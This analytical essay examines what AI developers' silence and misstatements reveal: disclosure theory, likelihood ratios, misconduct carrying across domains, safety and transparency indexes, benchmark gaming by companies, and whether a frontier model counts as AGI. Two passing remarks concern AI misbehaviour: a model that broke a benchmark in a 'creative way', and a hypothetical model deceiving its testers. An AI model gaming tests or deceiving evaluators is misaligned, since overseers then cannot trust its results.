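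In the lecture notes, Smith suggests using Dye's explanation where it is unclear whether managers have the information, and looking to costs where they obviously do. A frontier developer knows its training compute and its largest data sources, so ignorance cannot excuse silence about them. It may not have measured the overlap between its training data and every benchmark, and it may not know what a subcontractor paid its workers. But a developer can also choose not to measure something it expects to be embarrassing. In that case it doesn't deserve the benefit of the doubt, especially if it advertises its score on a benchmark it chose not to check for overlap.

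### Whether people are suspicious enough

Unravelling depends on buyers treating silence as bad news. If they give silent firms the benefit of the doubt, firms with bad news can safely keep quiet. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player, the sender, received a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could show it to the other player, the receiver, or leave the report blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones, whatever the true number was.

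If unravelling were complete, only senders with a 1 would leave the report blank. If every sender left it blank, receivers would do best to guess the average, 3, so senders with a 4 or 5 should disclose. The remaining numbers average 2, so senders with a 3 should disclose next. The 1s and 2s then average 1.5, so senders with a 2 should disclose too. A fully suspicious receiver would therefore guess 1 whenever the report was blank.

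Senders disclosed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when a number was withheld. Jin and colleagues also asked senders what they expected receivers to guess. The senders were right on average, and those who expected more generous guesses withheld more, so their silence was a reasonable response to receivers who were too trusting.

Receivers were credulous when they did not get repeated feedback about the true numbers. People who follow AI usually lack such feedback too. The public learned about Anthropic's pirated books, for example, only years after the company had downloaded them. Otherwise, the game made suspicion easy, because receivers knew that the sender had a number and could reveal it for free. Real developers have plausible excuses for silence, which could make observers even more forgiving. However, the players had no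 prior opinion of each other, so the experiment cannot rule out that people who already dislike a developer read far too much into its silence.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied missing information about AI products in *When Life Gives You AI*. Over ten rounds, participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. One group saw no information about the systems' quality, a second saw only each system's accuracy, and a third saw both accuracy and a score for data quality.

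With no information, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common, and they learned little from experience. Showing them accuracy alone helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Even participants who saw both scores, though they avoided the bad systems, handed over only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. The experimenters decided what to reveal, so the study does not show how people interpret a company's choice to stay silent. It does suggest that people without information can trust AI too much or too little, and that even partial disclosure is useful.

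### Models of AI developers' silence

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models two AI laboratories, one of which may find verifiable evidence that its system has a dangerous capability. If that laboratory publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, for example by patching software. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so the rival takes the warning as a hint that the laboratory is ahead and may speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses the most when its rival speeds up.

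As a result, advanced laboratories stay silent more often. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18% of the advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 28% of the less advanced ones. Two laboratories can have the same evidence and the same cost of preparing a report, yet only the less advanced one will publish. When Ding lets laboratories report to defenders confidentially, without the rival seeing, the reporting rates rise to 31% and 33%. Most of the difference between the two groups therefore came from fear of the rival, not from how much they cared about accidents.

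Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, not from data on real companies. The model also concerns warnings about dangers rather than facts about training, and it assumes that laboratories can't fake a warning. It therefore shows that a laboratory with no misconduct to hide can have a strong reason to stay silent, but not how often real laboratories are silent for that reason. Silence is also only weak evidence of safety in the model. In the same example, 20% of projects have a dangerous finding, and an observer who sees no public warning should still put the chance of one at about 16.5%, because most laboratories with such a finding don't disclose it.

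*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) gives a less charitable reason to expect little disclosure. It argues that Grossman and Milgrom's prediction can fail for AI products because companies may win more users with signs of trustworthiness, such as a flattering manner, than with information that helps people check an answer. The argument is about what a model shows its users, so it applies to training only by analogy. But if customers respond to a reassuring tone, a developer with an excellent training record has less reason to publish it.

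### Silence compared with a false statement

An observer can use the likelihood ratio to judge a particular developer in light of these considerations. The example below uses invented percentages and assumes the observer initially thinks the developer is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

| What the observer learns | Chance if untrustworthy | Chance if trustworthy | Likelihood ratio | New belief that the developer is untrustworthy |
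|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps its training practices secret | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| It discloses them fully | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| It withholds a fact that most of its rivals publish | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| It made a false statement about training | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |

Secrecy barely changes the observer's belief that a developer is untrustworthy. In this example, 95% of untrustworthy developers are secretive, but so are 80% of trustworthy ones. The ratio is 95 divided by 80, or about 1.2, so the belief moves only from 50% to 54%. A false statement that outsiders can expose moves it to 86%, because trustworthy developers make such statements much less often than untrustworthy ones, even though most untrustworthy developers never make one.

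When most developers keep their training practices secret, an observer learns more from the few that publish them than from the rest. In this example, a trustworthy developer is four times as likely as an untrustworthy one to disclose fully, so full disclosure lowers the observer's estimate of the chance that a developer is untrustworthy from 50% to 20%.

The example also depends on the period. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) says that AI development was broadly open before 2020. Suppose that only 20% of trustworthy developers and 60% of untrustworthy ones were secretive then. The ratio would have been 3, and secrecy would have raised the belief that a developer was untrustworthy to 75%. A reader who remembers that period may still react to secrecy as if it were unusual.

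An observer should not count each silence as separate evidence, because several silences may come from one decision by the developer's legal department. If a developer withholds ten facts about its training because of one such decision, the ten silences are a single piece of evidence, and the observer's belief should stay close to 54%. Counting them separately, by multiplying the ratio of 1.2 by itself ten times, would raise the belief to about 85%, nearly as high as after a false statement.

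### When the whole industry is silent

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that 80% of trustworthy developers are secretive. Nobody has a list of developers known to be trustworthy, so nobody can count how many of them are secretive. An observer who based the estimate on the leading companies, nearly all of which are secretive, would be assuming that those companies are trustworthy, which is what the observer was trying to find out. The companies may be silent because they have all done the same thing and want to hide it.

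Other industries give reason to take this possibility seriously. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical companies to describe how AI developers could conceal or distort evidence of risk. For decades, the large American cigarette makers all denied that smoking had been shown to cause cancer, so a smoker who compared them would have found nothing unusual about any of them.

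There is also some evidence of a shared fault among AI developers. According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), respondents to the US Copyright Office's inquiry reported that training datasets commonly include pirated works. Some respondents have an interest in the matter, so their word is not enough. The court records on Anthropic's and Meta's use of pirate libraries are stronger evidence. Lawyers chose which companies to sue, so these two are not a fair sample of the industry, but their conduct is a reason not to assume that silence about data sources is innocent just because it is common.

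Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that most leading developers used data they had no right to use. The observer also guesses that there is a 90% chance the whole industry would be silent about its sources if this were true, and a 60% chance if it were false. These numbers are invented too. Silence is 1.5 times as likely if misuse is widespread, so the industry's silence should raise the observer's estimate of widespread misuse from 50% to 60%. This lowers the observer's opinion of the silent developers as a group but gives no reason to prefer one to another.

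The inference is limited to silence about data sources. If many developers are also silent about training compute, that doesn't suggest a shared fault in the same way, since there is usually nothing improper about using a lot of computing power.

A developer's silence is more revealing when similar companies disclose the same kind of information about their own models, because their disclosure weakens both of the usual excuses. The developer could probably find the information out, and publishing it would probably do only tolerable competitive harm. IBM's openness about its training data reveals little about OpenAI's silence, because the two companies are not in a similar position.

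A developer's disclosures can also be compared with its own earlier ones. AI21 Labs had already shown that it could produce figures for its training compute and energy use when it stopped publishing them, so it is unlikely to have stopped because it didn't know them. The new figures may have been less flattering, or the company may have become more worried about competitors. Neither reason would be dishonest, but a developer that stops publishing such figures has more to explain than one that never published them.

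One company's disclosure can also lead its competitors to disclose. In *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, Dye and Sridharan (1995) describe how, after Citibank reported the level of default on its loans to developing countries, other banks made similar announcements to influence how investors valued them. If one of the leading AI laboratories published the training compute for its newest model, its competitors would face similar pressure, and outsiders could learn more from a competitor's refusal to follow than from today's shared silence.

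## Does unreliability in one area predict unreliability in another?

A developer that misleads people about its training practices might still tell the truth about safety. Different teams may handle the two subjects, and a company can care a lot about one and little about the other. Anyone who trusts a developer's safety claims less because it misled people about training is assuming that unreliability in one area predicts unreliability in another. Researchers who tested this assumption in other industries found that it often holds, but the link is too weak to show whether any particular firm is unreliable in both.

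### The argument for distrust

In January 2025, while the FrontierMath affair was still unfolding, the economist Paul Romer made the argument forcefully in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He was answering Epoch's Elliot Glazer, who had written that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal test results. Romer took Glazer to mean that liars eventually get caught and then lose more in reputation than they gained by lying.

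Romer thought this was true of science, where one faked result used to end a career, but not of technology markets in which the winner takes nearly everything. There, a lie only has to last until the firm has a lead nobody can overcome. When the truth comes out, customers who want to leave have no other firm to go to.

Romer's reasoning about a benchmark also applies to safety. A developer that gains by exaggerating a test score while competing for the lead also gains by playing down a danger. The same executives are responsible for both kinds of claim, and outsiders usually find safety claims harder to check. On this view, a deception about training matters mainly because it shows that the developer will deceive people when it benefits from doing so.

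Romer's forecast was only partly right. He was certain that OpenAI would not let Epoch assess o3 independently, yet in April Epoch published its own, much lower score. He could fairly reply that the test was a poor one, because OpenAI already had most of the problems. He had also pointed out that OpenAI would see the questions in the reserved set and could pay mathematicians to solve them. Even so, Epoch published a result that embarrassed its sponsor. OpenAI also has not gained an unbeatable lead, since Anthropic and Google still compete closely with it. The incentive Romer described could still exist, because a firm may lie to gain such a lead even if it never succeeds.

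### What courts made of the same idea

The old legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything") expresses this inference. In its strict form, it requires a jury to ignore all testimony from a witness who lied about one point.

Few courts still apply it that way. American judges who use the maxim generally tell jurors that if a witness lied deliberately about something important, they may disbelieve the rest of the testimony but do not have to. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote the leading American treatise on evidence, considered even this version worthless, because jurors are free to disbelieve a witness anyway. India's Supreme Court held in 1957 that the maxim was only a rule of caution. In *Kadia v. Gonzales* (2007), an American appeals court criticised an immigration judge for failing to separate serious lies from innocent mistakes and harmless exaggerations.

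Courts have good reason to be wary, because people often lie for a reason that applies to only one subject. A witness may lie about where he spent the night to hide an affair, yet truthfully describe the robbery he saw on the way home. If a developer hides where it got its training books because it fears a lawsuit, that fear doesn't give it a reason to falsify a safety test.

### Three ways misconduct can spread

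The most familiar explanation is culture. If managers break one rule and still get promoted, their staff learn that other rules are optional. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weak Corporate Culture Creates Risk of Inaccurate Financial Reporting* (2017) begins with Wells Fargo, the American bank whose employees opened accounts customers had not asked for. That scandal broke in September 2016. Within two years, the bank had also admitted charging hundreds of thousands of borrowers for car insurance they did not need, and regulators had fined it $1 billion over the insurance and its mortgage fees.

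Weak internal controls can cause trouble in several areas even if no one is dishonest. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to check its own work, such as audits, approvals and codes of conduct, and many cover the whole firm. A developer that can't trace where its training data came from may keep equally poor records of its safety tests.

Incentives are the third possibility, and the one Romer had in mind. A company about to miss a profit forecast can exaggerate its revenue, put off maintenance and underpay its staff, all for the same reason. For an AI developer, the pressure might come from a launch date. A team that is late can run the benchmarks on a version of the model chosen to score well and also cut the safety tests short.

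These explanations lead to different predictions. If a bad culture is the cause, misconduct should occur in good years and bad ones, and under more than one chief executive. If weak controls are the cause, it should end when the firm fixes them. If incentives are the cause, it should come and go with the pressure.

### Evidence from other industries

#### Unfaithful executives

In 2015 hackers released data on 36 million accounts at Ashley Madison, a website for married people seeking affairs (UT News, *Marital Infidelity and Professional Misconduct Linked, Study Shows*). Griffin, Kruger and Maturana used the data to compare people's private and professional conduct (*Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings*, 2019). Financial advisers with a record of misconduct were twice as likely to have used the site as advisers in a comparison group. The same was true of people whom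 the US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of white-collar crime. Companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer used the site were more than twice as likely to have engaged in corporate misconduct. The published version of the study also reports a similar link among police officers. Differences between regions, firms, executives and local cultures did not explain the results.

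A company's internal controls and profit targets can hardly explain why its chief executive is unfaithful, so the link probably reflects something about the person. That trait may not be dishonesty, because people who enjoy taking risks might be more likely both to have affairs and to break rules at work. The finding is about individuals, whereas many people help decide how a large company trains a model. It applies best where one person made the decision, as when an Anthropic co-founder downloaded the pirated books.

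#### Fines and later accounting problems

Kedia, Rajgopal and Luo (2015), in *Culture of weak compliance and financial reporting risk*, thought that earlier research had blamed corporate misconduct too much on "bad apples" and too little on "bad barrels". They examined 22,885 firm-years (one company in one year) from 1994 to 2011. Companies that had broken rules on product safety, competition, worker safety or the environment were more likely to misreport their finances later.

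In a later version of the work, Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2018) controlled for executive pay, corporate governance, weak internal controls, the record of each firm's industry and anything specific to each chief executive. Their results support the idea that an organisation can have a fault that outlasts the person at the top. However, they inferred culture from the violations, which could have had other causes.

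A larger study, of 48,946 firm-years at 6,297 American companies from 2000 to 2019, gives a better idea of the size of the effect. It compared companies that federal agencies had penalised for non-financial violations with similar unpenalised companies. The measure was how often they issued accounting restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. Restatements can follow fraud or an honest error, so they measure unreliability more than dishonesty.

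In the year of a penalty, companies were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to restate their accounts, compared with an average chance of about 9%. They were about 7.5 points more likely to do so in some later year, an increase of about a third on the average chance of 22%. This later increase appeared mostly after the author had matched penalised companies to similar ones and adjusted for the year and the companies' finances. In the raw data, the gap in later restatements was only about two points, so an investor who simply avoided every company with a fine would have gained little protection.

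Researchers found that American drug companies that failed safety inspections were more likely to restate their accounts, but a study of Taiwanese firms found no link between weak controls over operations and restatements. Part of the association could also arise because regulators and lawyers look harder at a company they have already caught, and so find more of its failures.

#### Firms that switch from one kind of misconduct to another

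In *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Aneesh Raghunandan of the London School of Economics uses the timing of violations to test whether culture or incentives explain misconduct. Companies that misled investors were more likely to break other rules in the same year, especially when doing so saved money quickly, as underpaying staff does. But they were no more likely to commit these money-saving violations in the year before or after. A bad culture should have led to more violations in those years too, so Raghunandan concluded that firms mostly break rules when they have an incentive to.

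He also found that wage theft (denying workers pay they are legally owed) was a better predictor of financial misconduct in industries where it was less common. A company that underpays workers when its competitors don't is more likely to be doing so deliberately, while a company in an industry where wage theft is widespread may just be sloppy. The same applies to AI developers that withhold information their competitors publish.

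Small violations can be an early warning because regulators find them sooner. According to Raghunandan, the SEC conducts around 1,000 investigations a year, and the American workplace safety agency might conduct almost 40,000. Missed publication dates could give a similar early warning about AI developers.

Raghunandan (2021) looked more closely at wage theft by large American companies between 2004 and 2015. Companies were 13.7% more likely to commit it in years when they only just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts. Wage theft became less common where appeals courts made executives personally liable for it, and more common where courts reduced their liability. Companies were less likely than usual to commit financial misconduct while their wage theft went undetected, but became more likely to do so after regulators caught them, apparently because they still needed to improve their results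 and wage theft had become riskier.

Raghunandan's two studies seem to disagree. In the first, he found wage theft and financial misconduct together, and in the second, he found that firms substituted one for the other. The way violations are dated may partly explain the difference. He knew when wage theft took place, but for most other violations agencies publish only the date they found or settled them. Culture also mattered, in that companies with poor compliance records were more likely to steal wages in the first place, but no more likely to switch to another kind of misconduct after being caught.

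If AI developers behave in the same way, catching one at a trick could push it towards a different trick. After LMArena tightened its rules, a company that badly needed a good headline could have gamed another benchmark, or a safety test for a reassuring result. A developer's good behaviour where it was caught would then be poor evidence of its behaviour elsewhere.

### What a doubled risk means

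Even if a warning sign doubles the risk of misconduct, most firms that show it may be innocent. Suppose that 10% of firms without the sign misbehave, and 20% of firms with it do. Of 100 firms with the sign, 20 are guilty and 80 are innocent, so someone who condemned all of them would be wrong four times out of five. If another 900 firms lack the sign, 90 of those are guilty, so condemning only the firms with the sign would also miss most of the guilty ones.

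Griffin and colleagues measured how much more common use of the website was among financial advisers with a record of misconduct than among those without one, which is a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 turns odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) into odds of 2 to 9 (about 18%).

With a ratio of this size, a false statement about training would be much weaker evidence that a developer is untrustworthy about safety than that it is untrustworthy about training. In the invented example with a ratio of 6, such a statement raised an observer's estimate of the chance that a developer was untrustworthy from 50% to 86%. If the ratio for safety claims were 2, the same estimate for safety should rise only to 67%. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI developers, but the studies of other industries give little reason to expect one much above 2 between areas that have little in common.

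Whether a modest increase matters depends on the decision. A 20% chance that a developer has misreported its safety tests is far too low to justify accusing it, but could easily justify having someone independent repeat the tests, especially if the model might help someone build a weapon.

### The halo effect

Observers tend to infer more from a single impression than the evidence warrants. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined ratings that army officers had given to aviation cadets, and found that the ratings for different qualities agreed too closely. The correlation between intelligence and physique, for instance, was 0.31. Thorndike concluded that the officers had formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every judgement, an effect he called a halo.

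People are often unaware that their general opinion of someone affects how they judge that person's specific traits. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students watched a recorded interview with a college teacher who had a foreign accent. He was warm towards his students in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to like his appearance and mannerisms, while those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating. The students denied that their general opinion of him had influenced these ratings.

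The effect can distort opinions of AI developers in either direction. A reader who learns that a company used pirated books may assume that its safety research is fake too. A reader impressed by a chief executive's frank talk about danger may assume that the company obtained its data properly. Romer warned academics about the opposite error, failing to consider that someone might be deceiving them on purpose, which he called "base-rate-blindness". Since people are prone to both errors, a strong feeling that a company is honest or dishonest is a poor guide to any particular claim it makes.

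### Do secretive AI developers get worse safety grades?

Published ratings allow a rough test of the argument on AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June and graded each company in each domain on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed.

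Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they made in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided eight broad commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a point when a company's own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average was 53%.

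The table lists these scores beside those from Wan and colleagues' transparency index. Most of the individual transparency scores appear in a summary by AIgazine, and Mistral's is in AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, 2026 (out of 4.3) | White House commitments, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | – | 53% |
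| Anthropic | 46 | 2.66 | 80% |
| Google | 41 | 2.01 | 77% |
| Amazon | 39 | – | 67% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 2.28 | 83% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 0.47 | – |
| Meta | 31 | 1.32 | 67% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0.87 | – |
| Mistral | 18 | 0.33 | – |
| xAI | 14 | 0.65 | – |

#### Transparency and safety grades

Eight companies have both a transparency score and a safety grade, and the Spearman rank correlation between the two is 0.79. This measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of companies and *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks. Anthropic is first in both orderings. DeepSeek has the largest difference, ranking fourth on transparency and seventh on safety. The squared differences add up to 18, so the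 correlation is 1 − 108/504.

More open companies got better safety grades, but this is only weak support for the argument. There are just eight companies, and most of the agreement comes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI taking the top three places in both rankings. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.2.

The safety index also partly measures disclosure. Ten of its 37 indicators belong to a domain called Information Sharing, and a company that publishes nothing about its safety tests will struggle to earn credit for them in other domains. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire have the five highest overall grades. The transparency index, in turn, gives points for publishing risk evaluations and safety measures. Because of this overlap, some correlation between the two indexes was almost guaranteed.

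One domain of the safety index, Current Harms, depends less on disclosure because it includes benchmark tests of how safely the models behave. Its correlation with transparency is stronger, at 0.91, whereas it should be weaker if overlapping criteria were the whole explanation. But the same panel graded the companies in every domain, as Thorndike's officers rated the same men on every quality, so a halo effect could have raised this figure.

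#### Secrecy about training

The correlation between transparency and safety grades disappears when the comparison is limited to disclosure about training. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored three or fewer of the transparency index's 34 points for disclosing the resources used to build a model, and Mistral scored none. These four rank first, second, sixth and eighth of the eight companies on safety, an average of 4.25. Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek disclosed more about how they built their models, and their average safety rank is 4.75.

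The known cases of concealment don't match the safety grades either. Anthropic, which said nothing about its pirate libraries, has the best grade, and OpenAI, whose funding of FrontierMath stayed hidden until it announced o3, has the second best. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because lawyers and journalists investigate the most prominent companies hardest. A developer with a poor grade may have hidden just as much without being caught.

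#### Transparency and promises

Six companies have both a transparency score and a score for the White House commitments. The correlation between the two is −0.26, which would mean that more open companies were slightly worse at showing they had kept their promises. Without IBM, the correlation is 0.31. Because removing one company reverses its direction, the result doesn't support a conclusion either way.

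The commitments also fit IBM poorly. IBM scored zero on the commitment to protect unreleased model weights, but it publishes the weights of its main models and so has less to protect.

These scores measure how well companies documented their efforts, not whether they kept their word. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. They also credited a company for a useful step even if its other conduct contradicted that step. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also aren't fully independent of the transparency scores, because two of the researchers worked on both projects and the team modelled its method on the earlier index.

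The Future of Life Institute came closer to testing reliability directly. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These four have the highest overall grades in the index, so a relatively good safety grade does not guarantee that a developer will keep a promise once it becomes hard to keep.

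### When distrust should carry over

Distrust of a developer's claims about training should extend to its safety claims most strongly when the same leaders are responsible for both, the same incentive applies and the claims are of the same kind. All three conditions hold when a developer exaggerates its benchmark scores at a launch and publishes safety test results alongside them. Its executives approve both sets of figures, and both help sell the product. The people who run the tests make similar choices for both, such as which version of the model to use and how many attempts to allow. After Meta entered a customised version of its Maverick model on LMArena, it was reasonable to ask whether the company had run its safety tests on the version it released.

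Anthropic had a legal reason for keeping quiet about the pirated books it downloaded, and that reason does not apply to a test of whether Claude can help someone make a weapon. So its silence is weak evidence that it would falsify such a test. The downloading itself may be more relevant, because Anthropic did it partly to avoid a "slog", and thorough safety testing is also laborious. That is some reason to check whether Anthropic gives its testers enough time, though it later spent millions of dollars on printed books, which counts in its favour.

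How far the same leaders control both training and safety depends on who can overrule the safety staff. The institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. Where executives make the final decisions on both training and safety, evidence about their honesty in one area is relevant to the other. A change of leadership weakens this inference but does not eliminate it. Meta put new people in charge of its AI work in mid-2025, but Mark Zuckerberg still runs the company, and the results of Kedia and colleagues suggest that a company's bad record can continue even after its chief executive leaves.

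Incentives can also be a reason to believe a developer that has misled people before. A company that inflated a benchmark score wanted its model to look good. The same motive would lead it to keep quiet if the model deceived its testers or failed a safety check, so a report of either is more credible than a reassuring one. Warnings that a model is dangerously capable are an exception, because they can also advertise its power.

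## Does a better model show that its developer is closer to AGI?

A model that beats its competitors shows that its developer is closer to AGI only if four assumptions are true: the model's high scores reflect real ability, the ability is general, it came from a method that will keep producing improvements, and this puts the developer ahead of its rivals. Each assumption can be false even if the earlier ones are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

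Some of the four are more doubtful than others. There is strong evidence that the best models of late 2026 have real and fast-growing abilities, at least in fields such as mathematics. Outsiders know much less about where those abilities came from, because developers keep the relevant training details secret.

### Choosing the best of many scores

A score can rise without any improvement in the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes, let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, the most of any company. Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

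Each score comes from a limited number of votes, so it includes some luck. Suppose a company has 27 versions of a model, all with a true score of 1200, and chance typically moves a measured score about 10 points up or down. One version tested once will score 1200 on average. The highest score among ten versions will average about 1215, and the highest among all 27 about 1220. A competitor with a better model, whose true score is 1210, will usually rank below the highest of the 27 if it tests that model only once.

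Singh and colleagues tested this with real votes by entering two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that 38-point gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and a developer that releases the better version has not misled anyone about that part. The part due to luck does not make the model any better to use.

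The same practice may explain why the top model sometimes changed so quickly. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues thought it unlikely that a company could top the ranking twice in a week unless it was testing several versions at once. Anyone who treated each change as news about the race to AGI was probably reading too much into it.

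Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on LMArena, and they disclosed this. But their argument about picking the highest score doesn't depend on who makes it, and it applies to any test that a developer can repeat in private.

### What the tests measure

A benchmark can also be a poor measure of the ability it is named after. Epoch AI, the institute behind FrontierMath, began publishing reviews of other organisations' benchmarks in autumn 2026. In one batch of eight, it rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Eight benchmarks are too few to represent the whole field, but it is not encouraging that only one was verified. Stewart (2026) reported in an earlier issue that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break Epoch's own board-game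 benchmark.

The test setup can matter as much as the questions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model. Astra got 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It got 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Both were records. The higher score better reflects what a customer with the right software could get from Astra, but it would be unfair to compare it with a competitor's result from the standard setup.

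Old test questions also make scores hard to interpret, because developers do not adequately report how much their training and test data overlap. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has an unusually clear example. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a new version from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and Sol scored 5.5%.

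The new flaws may have been harder, so the fall doesn't prove that either model had memorised the old ones. But a reader who saw only the first pair of scores would have thought that both models had nearly mastered the task and that Astra was a modest improvement. The second pair suggests that neither had mastered it and that Astra was far better.

### FrontierMath and the evidence of real progress

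Despite these problems, high scores can reflect real gains in ability. When Epoch launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. By September 2026 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. Later that month it solved the last problem that no model had solved, as the QbitAI writer henry reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

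OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and had most of the solutions, so this result is worth checking against another company's. Anthropic had no such arrangement, yet its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. OpenAI's special access therefore can't explain most of the rise from 5%, and the revision of the problems is unlikely to explain a change that large either.

Problems that nobody has solved provide better evidence, because their answers cannot be in the training data. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. OpenAI published a proof, produced with Astra's help, that lowers it to 186. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes Epoch's new benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. A model must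 prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, and the statements are written in a formal language so that a computer can check the proofs.

The first assumption is therefore well supported for mathematics. An observer still has to check it for each new claim, and should give more weight to results from fresh questions and outside testers than to a score the developer chose.

### Whether Astra is AGI

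Astra's release on 3 September 2026 led several prominent people to talk about AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra a "generational leap in capability" and said it could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also spoke of the arrival of AGI that week. Both men's companies profit from enthusiasm about AI, but whether they are right depends on what they mean by AGI.

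OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra gave little evidence of whether the model meets that definition. OpenAI has its own test of such work, GDPval, but it published no GDPval result for Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) pointed out.

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs an adapted version covering 44 occupations. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that Astra scored about 80 Elo points lower than Sol on this version. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is 80 points ahead should win 1/(1 + 10^(−80/400)) of its contests, or about 61%. Astra gained about as many points on a different test, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks. Neither result compares Astra with human workers, so they don't establish whether it meets OpenAI's definition.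 They also don't show the uniform advance that "generational leap" suggests.

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI differently, as a system that can learn any skill a human can, and as efficiently. Astra did very well on part of this, needing fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. But "any skill" covers far more than turn-based games. The foundation describes its tests as measuring the gap that remains between current AI and AGI, and a model can close the gap measured by one test while other gaps remain.

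So the case for calling Astra AGI is stronger under the second definition than under the first, though someone could reasonably reject both. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 paper, notes that researchers also disagree about intelligence and generality, the concepts AGI is built from. People can therefore disagree about whether Astra is AGI even if they agree about everything it can do.

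### Open-ended work

A more useful question is how far ability at one kind of task carries over to others. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as with code or a mathematical proof. It is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research topic, where people may disagree about what counts as success or have to wait years to learn whether the choice was a good one.

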